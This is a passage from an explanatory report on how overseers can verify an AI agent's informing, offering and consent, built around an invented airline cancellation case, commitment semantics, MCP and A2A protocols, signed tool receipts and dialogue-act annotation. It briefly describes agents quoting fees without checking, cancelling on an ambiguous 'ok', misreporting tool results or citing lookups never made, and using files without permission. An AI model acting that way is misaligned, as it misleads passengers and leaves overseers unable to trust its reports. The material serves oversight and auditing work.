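permit(x,y,p)  C(x, y, EFp)   C(x, y, ¬xI¬Fp)   C(x, G, permit(x,y,p) ⇝ ¬C(y,G,¬RFp))
```

G is the group in which the parties are dealing, such as a marketplace with its own rules. B means "believes", I means "intends", ¬ means "not" and ⇝ means "leads to". F means "at some point from now on", and the letter in front of it shows which course of events it applies to. R is the actual course, E is at least one possible course, and A is every possible course.

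| Act | True | Sincere | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The sender answers for p being so | The sender answers for believing p | The sender has reason to know p |
| Request | The receiver will do p | The receiver will intend to do p | The receiver has already committed to accepting such requests |
| Promise | The sender will bring p about | The sender intends to | The sender can make p happen if it promises to |
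| Permit | p may happen | The sender does not intend to stop p | The sender has the authority to lift any commitment against p |

The "justified" column is useful to an overseer. Agent B, which wrote "$90" to every passenger without looking up the fee, breaks this commitment even when the fee is $90. This is because ⇝ covers relevantly similar situations as well as the actual one, and B's figure would be wrong in some of them.

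The definition of permission also improves on FIPA's treatment of agreement, which reduces agreement to a report of what somebody intends. A passenger who permits a cancellation claims the authority to lift the airline's commitment not to cancel. If the person typing is not the ticket holder, that claim is false and the airline is still committed not to cancel.

The entry for "request" is odd because it makes the receiver the debtor. Taken literally, it means that an agent that asks a passenger for $50 has made her owe it. Singh gives a milder explanation, that the sender only expects the receiver to commit, but this expectation is not part of the definition. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) points out that "one cannot directly commit somebody else", so in its system a request creates only a precommitment. The receiver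 can turn it into a commitment by accepting, or cancel it by refusing, and it lapses if the receiver does neither before a time limit. An overseer should use this version, or the record will show passengers owing whatever an agent has asked them for.

### How a commitment begins and ends

Most commitments in commerce are conditional, since a seller promises goods only if the buyer pays. Yolum and Singh, in *Commitment Machines*, give three rules for updating them, in which Cₓ means that x owes something to the other party:

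```
1.  Cₓ p         ends when p becomes true.
2.  Cₓ (p ⇝ r)   ends when p becomes true, and Cₓ r takes its place.
3.  Cₓ (p ⇝ r)   ends when r becomes true before p, and nothing takes its place.
```

Suppose a merchant commits to sending a receipt if the customer pays. Once the customer pays, the merchant owes her a receipt unconditionally (rule 2), and sending it ends the commitment (rule 1). If the merchant sends the receipt before she pays, its commitment also ends (rule 3), but this does not oblige her to pay, because she never committed to paying.

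A commitment machine uses such rules to describe a protocol. Yolum and Singh's example is a simplified version of NetBill, a protocol for selling electronic goods. A flowchart of NetBill would prescribe a request, a quote, an acceptance, the goods, the payment and the receipt, in that order. The commitment machine specifies only how each message changes the parties' commitments, and the software infers which commitments are in force. A merchant can therefore send an unrequested quote, or deliver the goods before quoting a price, without breaking the protocol. So an unusual order of events in a log is not in itself a fault.

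A commitment can end in several ways. The names in brackets are the ones that programmers tend to use.

| Stage | What brings it about | A voucher offer, as an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor takes on the commitment | The airline offers a voucher |
| Triggered (detached) | The condition comes true | The passenger chooses the voucher |
| Fulfilled (discharged) | The debtor does what it owed | The airline issues the voucher |
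| Expired | The condition does not come true in time | The passenger never replies |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | The airline takes back the offer |
| Released | The creditor lets the debtor off | The passenger says not to bother |
| Broken (violated) | The debtor does not deliver in time after the trigger | She chose the voucher and none arrived |

Researchers disagree about who may cancel a commitment. Yolum and Singh allow the debtor to cancel, usually while taking on another commitment as compensation, whereas Fornara and Colombetti allow only the creditor to cancel. If an airline withdraws a voucher that a passenger has already chosen, an overseer following Yolum and Singh would look for the compensation, while one following Fornara and Colombetti would wait for the deadline and record a breach. The overseer has to choose one rule before reading the log.

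Yolum and Singh also let the creditor assign a commitment to a new creditor, and the debtor delegate it to a new debtor. In their definition, delegating eliminates the original commitment, so an airline that delegates a refund to a payment company would owe the passenger nothing, which she might reasonably dispute. A monitor for consumer cases should probably keep listing the airline as a debtor until the money arrives.

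In Fornara and Colombetti's system, the content of a commitment has a time period attached. Some content must hold throughout the period, such as "the fee is $90 until midnight", and some must come true at some point within it, such as "you'll have your refund within a week". Each starts out undefined and then permanently becomes true or false. The fee claim can therefore become false at any moment before midnight, but the refund promise can't become false until the week is over.

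*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a programming system. A developer specifies which events create a commitment, trigger it and fulfil it, and the software infers the rest from timestamped messages. In the main example, a seller's offer creates a commitment to ship the goods within five seconds of payment, if the buyer pays at least the asking price within five seconds of the offer. If the seller breaks that commitment, a second one requires it to refund the buyer within two seconds. The protocol has only six kinds of message but 658 possible complete runs, including some in which the seller ships before the buyer's acceptance arrives. Listing the acceptable runs by hand would be impractical, but each commitment takes only a few lines to write.

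### The airline case in commitments

In the invented case, the agent wrote to the passenger, stating the $90 fee, mentioning a $330 refund and a $420 voucher, and asking "Shall I go ahead?" We assume for now that the message reached her, that mentioning the voucher was an offer, and that the airline is the debtor.

1. Before the conversation, the airline owes the passenger the flight she paid for.
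2. The agent states the fee. The airline now answers to her for the figure: C(airline, passenger, the fee is $90).
3. The agent presents two options, which create two conditional commitments: C(airline, passenger, she chooses the refund ⇝ $330 goes to her card) and C(airline, passenger, she chooses the voucher ⇝ she gets a $420 voucher).
4. The agent asks whether to go ahead. The passenger owes nothing as a result, since nobody can commit her by asking.
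5. The passenger types "ok". If this answers the question about cancelling, she has released the airline from the flight. She may also have triggered one of the two conditional commitments, but the log does not show which.
6. The agent cancels the booking. This is within the airline's rights only if step 5 released it.
7. The agent issues the voucher. This ends the voucher commitment whether or not she chose it, by Yolum and Singh's third rule.

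| Commitment | What a monitor can mark from the log | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is $90 | Undecided | The fare rules in force when the agent wrote |
| Fly the passenger | Released, if "ok" was hers and meant "cancel" | Evidence of who typed it |
| Voucher, if she chooses it | Fulfilled | A successful result from the voucher tool |
| Refund, if she chooses it | Undecided | Asking her which option she meant |

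An overseer could easily misread the third row. A monitor would correctly report that the airline fulfilled its voucher commitment, but the airline can do that without the passenger's agreement, so the report does not show that she wanted the voucher. If she meant the refund, the airline still owes her $330, and the voucher does not pay it.

The monitor can't mark the refund as broken either, because the agent never said when the money would arrive. To make a breach detectable, the airline would have to set deadlines in its terms. Here is the refund commitment in a simplified version of the notation from *Azorus*, with invented deadlines:

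```
commitment Refund, Airline to Passenger
  create      offer
  detach      choose_refund    within 24 hours of the offer
  discharge   card_refund      within 7 days of the choice
              where amount >= 330
```

With this rule, a monitor could flag an overdue refund automatically. But the rule depends on a "choose_refund" event, and the word "ok" does not create one. The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask the passenger to choose between the refund and the voucher before it acts.

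The two parties may also have different records. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), Chopra points out that messages can cross in transit, so a customer may conclude that a merchant is committed while the merchant concludes that it is not. Suppose the agent sends a correction, "Sorry, the fee is $120", just as the passenger types "ok". Her reply comes after the correction in the airline's log but before it on her phone. An overseer who has only the airline's log would wrongly conclude that she accepted the higher fee.

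Singh's definition of "inform", like FIPA's, does not require receipt, so the airline is responsible even for a figure that its agent emailed to an abandoned address. The overseer has to check uptake separately.

### Checking truth and sincerity

Singh keeps a place for mental states by making sincerity one of a speaker's commitments, but he concedes that this commitment is hard to check. An observer might catch an agent making contradictory statements at about the same time, or draw out its beliefs through further conversation, but only with strong assumptions about how the agent works. Singh concludes that sincerity commitments cannot be used in open systems. He replies to the objection that the other two claims remain, and that mental-state definitions fail because almost everything in them is uncheckable. This is a good reply for fees and refunds, where the passenger's loss depends on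 the figure quoted and the money paid. It is weaker for promises, because an airline can promise refunds it doesn't intend to pay, and nothing will look wrong until the first deadline passes.

Truth can be just as hard to observe. Fornara and Colombetti assume that a "notifier" changes the content of a commitment from undefined to true or false, but they do not specify it further. Somebody has to build the notifier, and it will usually consult a database. Singh relies on an authority within the group for facts that exist by convention, such as who won an auction. A cancellation fee is also such a fact because the airline's published terms set it, and the overseer can look it up. The claim "your bag is on the next flight" depends instead on where the bag is. If the only evidence is a baggage record, the monitor can establish only that the agent repeated the record, and should mark the commitment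 as "matches the record" instead of "true".

Jones and Artikis, two other contributors to *Research Directions*, doubt that an assertion is a commitment. They agree that what a speaker asserts ought to be true, but compare this "ought" to the one in "The meat ought to be ready", said of a joint that has been in the oven for 90 minutes. Nobody has broken an obligation if the meat is still raw. They hold that assertions are supposed to be reliable indicators, and that only some acts, such as promises and orders, create obligations. Singh answers that they consider only practical commitments, to do something, and not dialectical ones, to stand by what one has said. This distinction is useful in the airline case. If the agent misstates the fee, the airline must at least correct the figure when the passenger challenges it. We can't tell from the word "inform" alone whether it must also honour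 the lower fee.

An agent can also keep all its commitments and still misbehave. Bentahar notes in the same work that agents may fulfil their commitments by unauthorised means, or break rules they never committed to. An agent could, for example, pay a promised refund after reading the passenger's card details from a file it had no permission to open. A record of commitments would not reveal this, so the overseer also needs the airline's access rules. Dignum complains that the link between commitments and behaviour is not well defined, since nothing makes an agent do what it owes. Chopra replies that commitments set the expectation by which an observer can call an agent non-compliant, that they are not meant to predict behaviour, and that sanctions are a separate matter. This reply seems sufficient for an overseer who judges acts afterwards.

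### Messages without labels

Singh's scheme assumes that each message is labelled with its type. He accepts that, among people, an observer has to infer beliefs and intentions to know whether an act took place, since a man who raises his arm may be signalling or just exercising. He sets this problem aside because his messages are labelled, but an agent writing to passengers does not send labelled messages. Somebody has to decide that "I could do a $420 voucher" was an offer before the overseer can apply the definition of "offer" to it, and that decision may again depend on the speaker's intentions.

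The overseer can limit the risk by asking what a passenger could reasonably take the words to mean in that setting. This is a public question, which the overseer can answer from the text, the airline's terms and how people usually talk to airlines. Some doubt remains, because even a clear label may be too coarse, as Singh argues in *Research Directions* with the example of a price quote. A quote reports the last trade on a stock exchange, but in a shop it is a firm offer, and in an auction it can both report the last bid and commit to giving priority to anyone who exceeds it. Singh therefore recommends that each community define its own list of acts instead of relying on a universal one. An airline could do this by publishing what its agent's standard phrases commit it to, though someone would still need to read passengers' replies.

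### Who owes the commitment

A commitment needs a debtor, but a language model, unlike an airline, has no money to refund and no reputation of its own to lose. Philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether such a system can assert anything.

Schlangen (2025) argues that chatbots produce only "loose talk", because assertion requires personhood and language models are not persons. He notes that someone convinced that chatbots do assert could accept that assertion requires personhood and conclude that chatbots are persons. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that only moral agents can make assertions. They argue that if machines cannot be held responsible, there is a "testimony gap" in what their outputs can give us reason to believe.

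In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the thesis that some chatbot output is assertion, but also find the objections weighty. They consider and reject two ways to resolve this conflict: that the chatbot asserts on someone else's behalf, and that its assertions are a kind of fiction. Marsili holds that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

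The view that suits an overseer best treats the agent as a spokesman. Its assertions are proxy assertions, and the people or companies behind it are responsible for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* attributes versions of this view to Nickel, to Green and Michel, and to Butlin and Viebahn, but argues that we can't make sense of our conversations with chatbots unless we attribute the commitments to the chatbots themselves. The paper has a point, since a passenger who writes "but you said $90" is addressing the agent and expects it to explain itself or correct the figure. But the agent can answer for the consistency of the conversation while the airline owes the $30 difference, much as a clerk answers questions about money that only the company can refund.

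This arrangement works for both assertions and promises if the airline has agreed to it. Without that agreement, an agent that promises a refund is trying to commit someone else. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, list this among the patterns that designers should avoid. In their example, one bookseller makes an offer to a customer in another's name, which violates the second bookseller's autonomy. They propose that the second bookseller make a standing commitment to accept such instructions from the first. The second bookseller then itself takes on each commitment to the customer.

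An overseer can look for a document that sets out the airline's standing commitment. If the airline authorised its agent to refund up to $500 and to issue vouchers, the $420 voucher falls within that commitment. But the airline may have given no such authority, or the agent may have invented a policy that no one at the airline has considered. The passenger can't tell these cases apart, and if the voucher was unauthorised, whether the airline owes her anything depends partly on contract law. The overseer should at least record separately what the agent's words purported to commit the airline to and whether the airline had agreed to stand behind words of that kind.

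Making the deployer the debtor doesn't work when the agent reports to the deployer itself. In the invented case, the agent also sends the airline a one-line report of the conversation. If the airline owes whatever its agent commits to, it owes the accuracy of this report to itself, which is not a commitment. The company that supplied the agent could be the debtor if it has a contract with the airline. Otherwise, the overseer should treat the report as a claim to compare with the log, since there is no creditor to complain if it is wrong.

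### From consensus to working systems

Researchers on agent communication largely settled the theoretical argument in favour of public standards. In *Research Directions*, drafted in 2011 and published in a journal in 2013, nine of them agreed that definitions for open systems must rest on social concepts instead of mental ones, that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for such systems, and that commitment is an important concept for replacing them. Several of the nine had built commitment-based languages themselves, so their agreement is less striking than a neutral panel's would be. They left open whether commitments are enough or whether definitions also need other concepts, such as the institutional power to open an auction.

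The agreement had little effect on practice. Jones and Artikis recall that FIPA asked for alternatives to its mental-state approach in about 2001 and received at least two, but still made the original approach its standard. JADE, a leading platform for building agents, supported FIPA's labels without implementing their meanings, and developers had no comparable software for commitments.

Recent systems supply some of that software. Cupid, the commitment language underlying Azorus, can translate each stage of a commitment into a database query, so an overseer with a suitable log could search for broken commitments. According to *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Azorus was still in alpha in 2025 and Cupid in beta. The same paper criticises current frameworks for language-model agents for relying on fixed workflows, which cope badly with exceptions.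 *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) continues this work with a programming model based on communicative actions, which can run over messages or shared memory.

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) applies commitments directly to language-model agents. The agents, which help technicians repair industrial machines, exchange labelled operations on a shared knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) instead of sentences. Each label creates a commitment. For example, an agent that sends INFORM commits to the returned facts being in the graph, and the receiver can check this by running the same operation again. The researchers used 500 synthetic problems to compare the system with agents that wrote to each other in free text.

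| Measure | Free text | G2CP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 67% | 90% |
| Claims with no support in the graph | 23% | 2% |
| Reasoning steps that the message log can verify | 42% | 100% |

On 21 real maintenance cases, G2CP reached the correct diagnosis in 18 and the free-text agents in 11. The difference is probably due more to the precise operations than to the commitments. Accuracy fell each time the researchers removed a feature, such as exact identifiers or limits on how far a search could go, but they did not test the system without its commitments. A single agent working alone also scored 100% on verifiable steps.

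Running an operation again shows that a claim matches the graph, so the check will miss an error in the graph itself. Ben Khaled and Monticolo specify such a check for requesting, informing, querying and updating, but not for PROPOSE, CONFIRM or REJECT, the labels closest to making an offer and answering one. An airline could use a system like this to verify that its booking agent passed the correct $90 to its chat agent. But G2CP replaces free text only between agents, so the chat agent would still write to the passenger in ordinary language, and her "ok" would have no label.

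## What to record so that the act can be checked later

An ordinary log of tool calls lacks much of the evidence an overseer needs, whichever standard they have chosen. In the invented airline case, the log doesn't show where the agent got the $90 figure, whether the message reached the passenger's screen, or who typed "ok". The airline probably can't recover these facts a month later, so it has to record them at the time.

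### What each entry proves

| Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words, as they appeared to the recipient | What she could have learned or accepted | Whether she read them, and which act they performed |
| The author of every turn | Which account or program produced it | Who was at the keyboard |
| The time of every turn and tool call | Whether the agent acted before it had an answer | The order in which the other party saw things |
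| Delivery status | How far the message got | Whether she understood it |
| The reply | That an answer came, and in what words | Which question it answered |
| Tool results the agent had before it spoke | What the agent was in a position to know | Whether the results were correct |

To check that the agent informed the passenger, the overseer relies mostly on the words, the delivery status and the tool results. Checking an offer requires the words, the time and the airline's terms. Checking consent depends on the author, the reply and the order of events.

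Where possible, the recorded words should be those shown on the passenger's screen. A chat window can translate a message or hide the end of it behind a "show more" link, and the $90 might be in the hidden part.

No delivery status shows that the passenger understood the message. "Sent" usually means only that the airline's software handed the message on. "Received" means that a server or phone at the other end stored it, though possibly in an account she abandoned a year ago. "Read" means that an app opened or displayed it, even if nobody looked. Her reply may show that she understood if it uses the content of the message. For example, "so I lose $90?" is much better evidence than "ok".

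Each reply should also include the identifier of the message it answers. If her "ok" crosses with a corrected fee, as in the earlier example, the identifier shows which fee she was answering.

### Free text and typed messages

Typed messages, such as FIPA's, label each act, so software can find every offer in a million logs and match it to an acceptance without interpreting sentences. The label is also evidence, because a sender can't easily deny making an offer that it labelled as one. Free text is harder to search, but passengers read and write it, and it can express things that a short list of labels can't, such as "I could do a voucher, but let me check first".

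A label can be wrong, as developers have found with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. In MCP, programs called servers provide tools, and agents reach them through programs called clients. If a server labels a tool "read-only", a client may skip asking the user for confirmation. But in a post about these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust.

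The label "offer" has the same weakness. The overseer still has to check whether some code applied it correctly. That is often easier than interpreting messages, because an engineer can inspect one piece of code rather than many differently worded sentences. If an agent labels a message "inform" and writes "I promise you a full refund", the overseer should go by the text, because the passenger never saw the label.

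### Asking the user through MCP

MCP has no message type for informing or offering. Its nearest equivalent to asking for consent is elicitation, a request for input from the user. In the version of 28 July 2026, it works like this:

1. The client calls a tool, such as an airline's cancellation tool.
2. The server returns a result marked "input_required", with a question and a form.
3. The client shows the form to the user.
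4. The client repeats the call with the user's response attached.
5. The server does the work and returns a result marked "complete".

In the invented airline case, the form and the response might look like this:

```
{ "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Cancelling costs $90. Which would you like?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
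        "choice": { "type": "string",
                    "enum": ["$330 to my card", "$420 voucher"] } },
      "required": ["choice"] } } }

{ "action": "accept", "content": { "choice": "$420 voucher" } }
```

This removes the ambiguity of "ok", because the passenger has to pick one of the two options. The Model Context Protocol specification allows three replies:

| Reply | What it means | What the overseer should not infer |
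|---|---|---|
| accept | The user approved and submitted the form | That she read the message above it |
| decline | The user explicitly refused | That she would refuse different terms |
| cancel | The user dismissed the form without choosing, or it failed to load | That she refused, or that she wants her booking cancelled |

"Cancel" is a poor name for an airline to use, because an overseer who searches the log for that word could mistake a closed window for an instruction to cancel the flight.

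An "accept" response can be misleading too. A form can have default values, which the specification recommends that clients fill in beforehand. If the client preselected the voucher, the passenger may have pressed "OK" without considering the refund, so the record should include any defaults. The client also decides how to display the form, so the server's copy of the question does not show what was on the screen. According to the *elicitation* documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official Python software, a client that is itself an agent may generate the response without asking anyone.

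Elicitation's second mode sends the user to a web page, for instance to pay. In this mode, "accept" means only that she agreed to the interaction. She may then have closed the page without paying, and the client doesn't receive the outcome directly. The specification also describes an attack in which one user starts a request and tricks another into completing it on the web page. The server must therefore verify that the same person took both steps, and must not rely on the client's identification of the user without checking it.

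Under the July version, the client calls the tool twice, and the first cancellation call may have done nothing except produce the question for the passenger. A call before her reply is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the agent acted without her consent. The overseer should compare the time of her reply with the time of the result marked "complete".

The same version leaves more of the record-keeping to the deployer. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which had linked the calls in a conversation, and of the redelivery of lost messages. If a connection breaks, the client must send the request again under a new identifier, so one question can appear twice in a log. The maintainers also plan to remove MCP's logging feature, and they recommend general-purpose logging tools instead. For *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*,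 Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same multi-agent system on MCP and on the Agent2Agent protocol. With MCP, they had to write the code that tracks the conversation themselves.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol can express

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents delegate work to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that one agent finds another through its "agent card", sends it messages and follows the resulting task, which may produce files or other output.

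A2A messages have fields for identifiers, the sender's role, the content and optional metadata, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, but no field that states whether a message is an offer, an acceptance or something else. An offer and a passing remark therefore differ only in their wording, unless the two developers have agreed on a metadata label. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in 2025, had labels such as "propose", "accept" and "reject", according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026).

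A2A's task states are a little more informative. "Rejected" resembles a refusal, and "input required" shows that the agent is waiting for an answer. "Completed" means the agent reports that it finished the work, which doesn't show that anyone agreed to the price.

A2A also treats the other agent as opaque, so the agent that delegates the work can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Suppose the airline's agent asks a partner airline's agent for the cancellation fee. The airline can log the answer, "$90", but not the lookup behind it. If the airline wants a record of the lookup, it has to require the partner to send one.

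Kang and Diponegoro examined five protocols, including MCP and A2A, for features that groups of agents would need to make decisions together, such as voting and a reliable audit trail. Of their 30 ratings, 24 were "absent", six were "partial" and none were "supported". They conclude that these protocols can carry a message such as a vote or a challenge, but can't interpret, validate or enforce it.

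Kang and Diponegoro didn't rate informing, offering or consenting, but the same conclusion seems to hold. A2A can carry the label "offer" in a metadata field, but it neither checks that the sender had authority to make the offer nor matches the offer to an acceptance. They also found that MCP had no tamper-evident log, which is a log where later changes can be detected. Their "partial" audit rating for MCP was based partly on sessions, which the July version has since removed. These findings cover only the protocols, and Kang and Diponegoro accept that developers can build the missing functions on top.

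### Signed receipts for tool results

An agent can misreport what a tool returned, or report a call it never made. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a check that relies on the runtime, the software that runs tools for the model.

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime carries it out.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. It adds a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
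3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its reply and tags each claim with its source, such as a tool result or an inference.
5. A checker finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

If the fare tool returned $90 and the agent wrote "$60", the checker would find the mismatch in step 5. If the agent cited a lookup that never happened, the checker would find no receipt for it.

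Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic replies in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu's overall figure is 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average about 87%. The check raised false alarms on 4% of correct replies and added roughly 12 milliseconds per reply, at no extra charge. The best alternative, a trained classifier, caught 68% of errors with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice caught 45% and added three to five seconds and about three cents per request.

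As with the probes for deception, false alarms add up over many conversations. If one reply in a hundred contained an error, 10,000 replies would produce about 90 correct alarms and 400 false ones. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones, and no one can tell from the receipts whether the fare database itself was wrong.

Basu writes that the signature protects the number of results, but the printed formula for the signature leaves out both that number and the key facts. Somebody with access to the stored receipts could change "90" to "60" in the key facts without invalidating the signature. A deployer can fix this by signing every field, and should also keep the original output so that an overseer can compare it with the hash.

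These signatures also use the same secret key to create and verify a receipt. An airline that holds the key could forge receipts, and a passenger would need the key to verify one, which would let her forge them too. The receipts therefore help the airline check its agent but give the passenger little protection against the airline.

### Records held by both parties

A passenger who distrusts the airline's log needs her own record. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which each person has a ledger that software can add to but not rewrite. An always-on service, which Liu calls an embassy, receives messages even when none of the person's agents is active.

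1. One party's agent sends a proposal and records it on that party's ledger.
2. The other party's embassy stores the proposal on its own ledger and returns receipts with the times.
3. Routine information needs only the sender's signature. A change to a commitment, such as a new deadline, needs a countersignature from the other party before either ledger treats it as settled.
4. If the parties disagree, or one doesn't answer within an agreed time, the matter goes to the two people. The proposal stays on the sender's ledger as unanswered.

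The last rule is a good one for offers and requests for consent, because silence never becomes agreement.

To make tampering detectable, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. When the two embassies synchronise, each also signs the other's latest hash. If an airline later changed a quoted fee from $90 to $120, its ledger would no longer match the hash the passenger's embassy signed.

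Liu has implemented the part that works within one person's system, but the exchange between parties is still a design, so nobody knows how well it would work between strangers. Liu also concedes that a party could show only the genuine entries that favour it.

An airline can immediately email the passenger the terms and her choice, so that she has a copy outside the airline's control. Many mail systems also add a signature from the sender's domain, which would make it hard for the airline to deny sending the email.

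### What a signature establishes

The Agent Payments Protocol handles purchases made by agents using mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or what a customer has agreed to pay. Liu calls it the closest deployed precedent for the countersigning scheme, because it has three levels of mandate and the merchant countersigns. The protocol covers one transaction at a time, whereas Liu's ledgers are meant to last a person's lifetime.

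A valid signature of this kind shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact content and that nobody has changed it since. A countersignature also shows that both parties' keys were used to sign the same terms, so neither party can later produce a different version.

A signature doesn't prove that the key's owner used it, that she read or understood the terms, or that the statements in them are true. It also doesn't prove when she signed, unless an independent service supplied the time. If the passenger's agent holds her key and signs for a $420 voucher, the signature shows only that the agent accepted the voucher. The overseer then has to find the earlier mandate in which she gave the agent that authority and check that the voucher is within the mandate's limits.

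### The airline log, rewritten

Here is a record of the invented airline case that would support all three checks. In it, the agent states its offers more clearly than before, and a form replaces the question "Shall I go ahead?".

| Time | Entry | Evidence kept | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Passenger asks to cancel | Sign-in as the ticket holder | Consent |
| 09:14:08 | Fare tool returns: fee $90, refund $330, voucher $420 | Signed receipt and original output | Informing |
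| 09:14:12 | Message 2 from the agent: "Cancelling costs $90. We offer $330 back on your card or a $420 voucher, until 9 tomorrow morning." | Text as displayed; received 09:14:13, displayed 09:14:20 | Informing, offer |
| 09:14:14 | First call to the cancellation tool returns "input_required" | Signed receipt; booking still active | Consent |
| 09:14:20 | Form 3 appears below message 2, with the refund and the voucher as choices and a "keep my flight" button | Image of the form; nothing preselected | Offer, consent |
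| 09:15:02 | Response to form 3: "accept", "$420 voucher" | Tap on the passenger's phone, in the signed-in session | Offer, consent |
| 09:15:04 | Second call to the cancellation tool returns "complete" | Signed receipt | Consent |
| 09:15:05 | Voucher tool issues $420 | Signed receipt | Offer |
| 09:15:09 | Airline emails the passenger the terms and her choice | Domain signature; received 09:15:11 | All three |
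| 09:15:15 | Agent reports: "Fee stated in message 2. Voucher chosen in form 3." | Links to both entries | All three |

In its report, the agent now refers to entries that the overseer can look up, instead of only stating, as in the original, that the passenger was informed and had agreed. The "keep my flight" button would send the reply "decline", so the overseer could find a refusal as easily as an acceptance.

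The tap came 42 seconds after the form appeared. That is long enough to read the message and choose, but also long enough for somebody else to pick up the passenger's unlocked phone.

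## Deciding which act the words performed

A passenger who taps "$420 voucher" on a form leaves little doubt about what she chose, but most passengers write sentences. Even with a complete record, the overseer then has to decide whether a sentence was an offer, an acceptance or just a remark. Trained people often disagree about this, and language models' classifications often differ from theirs.

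### Why the wording doesn't settle the act

"Can you tell me what it costs to cancel?" is literally a question about the agent's abilities, but a passenger who writes it wants to know the fee. Linguists call this an indirect request. "I want to cancel" is grammatically a statement and usually works as an instruction. But if the passenger then writes "what would I lose, though?", she was only starting to ask about cancelling, and an agent that cancelled after her first message acted too soon.

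Hedged offers, such as "I could do a $420 voucher" in the invented airline case, are hard to recognise. The agent also uses that message to inform and ask, so an overseer who gives it only one label will miss the other acts.

The passenger's "ok" could mean "I've read that", "I accept that the fee is $90" or "go ahead". What the passenger writes next often shows which. For example, a passenger who writes "ok, and what if I change the date?" is only acknowledging the message. In the invented log, nothing follows the "ok" because the agent cancelled the booking straight away.

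### The ISO scheme for labelling dialogue

Dialogue-act annotation means labelling each part of a conversation with the act it performs. The international standard for it, ISO 24617-2, first appeared in 2012, and ISO confirmed the 2020 edition as current in May 2026.

An annotator divides the conversation into segments, which are stretches of words that perform an act and can be shorter than a message. According to DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2*, the annotator then marks who is addressing whom, the function of the segment (such as informing or offering), its dimension, any qualifiers, and the earlier acts it depends on. The dimension is the side of the conversation that the act concerns. ISO (2012) lists nine:

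| Dimension | What the act concerns | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The business at hand | "Please cancel my flight" |
| Auto-Feedback | Whether the speaker has understood | "I see" |
| Allo-Feedback | Whether the other party has understood | "No, you've misread me" |
| Turn Management | Who speaks next | "Let me finish" |
| Time Management | Pauses and delays | "One moment" |
| Discourse Structuring | The order of topics | "Now, about your refund" |
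| Social Obligations Management | Greetings, thanks, apologies | "Sorry about that" |
| Own Communication Management | Correcting one's own words | "Tuesday, I mean Wednesday" |
| Partner Communication Management | Correcting or completing the other's words | Supplying a word the other can't find |

Separating Task from Auto-Feedback helps in interpreting "ok". A segment can have functions in several dimensions, so "ok" can both show that the passenger understood an offer and accept it. Although accepting an offer implies some understanding of it, a passenger can understand an offer without accepting it, so the overseer needs evidence for the Task label in particular.

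Here is one way to annotate the invented exchange:

| Words | Function in the Task dimension | What annotators might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancelling costs $90" | Inform | Very little |
| "$330 would go back to your card" | Inform, or offer | Whether this is a consequence or an option |
| "I could do a $420 voucher" | Offer | Whether "could" makes it tentative |
| "Shall I go ahead?" | Offer to act, or request for permission | What "ahead" refers to |
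| "ok" | Accept offer, or none | Whether she accepted anything, and which option |

An annotator who labels "ok" as an acceptance must also link it to the offer it accepts. There are two possible offers, so the annotator will notice the ambiguity when trying to add the link.

Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues describe qualifiers for certainty, conditionality and sentiment in *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard*. "I suppose so" is an uncertain acceptance, and "yes, if it's only $90" is a conditional one. An overseer who records both as "yes" loses the information needed to judge what the passenger agreed to.

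### How often annotators agree

Two people who label the same conversation will sometimes agree by chance, especially if one label is very common. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 passenger replies as acceptances, but choose which 90 at random. They will still agree on about 82 replies, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for this:

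```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two random annotators would score 0 despite agreeing on 82% of the replies.

Language models can come close to human annotators when the labels have clear definitions. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), two people labelled 105 conversation turns using a new set of labels, with definitions and examples. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84. GPT-4o, given the same definitions, scored 0.82 with one of them and 0.77 with the other.

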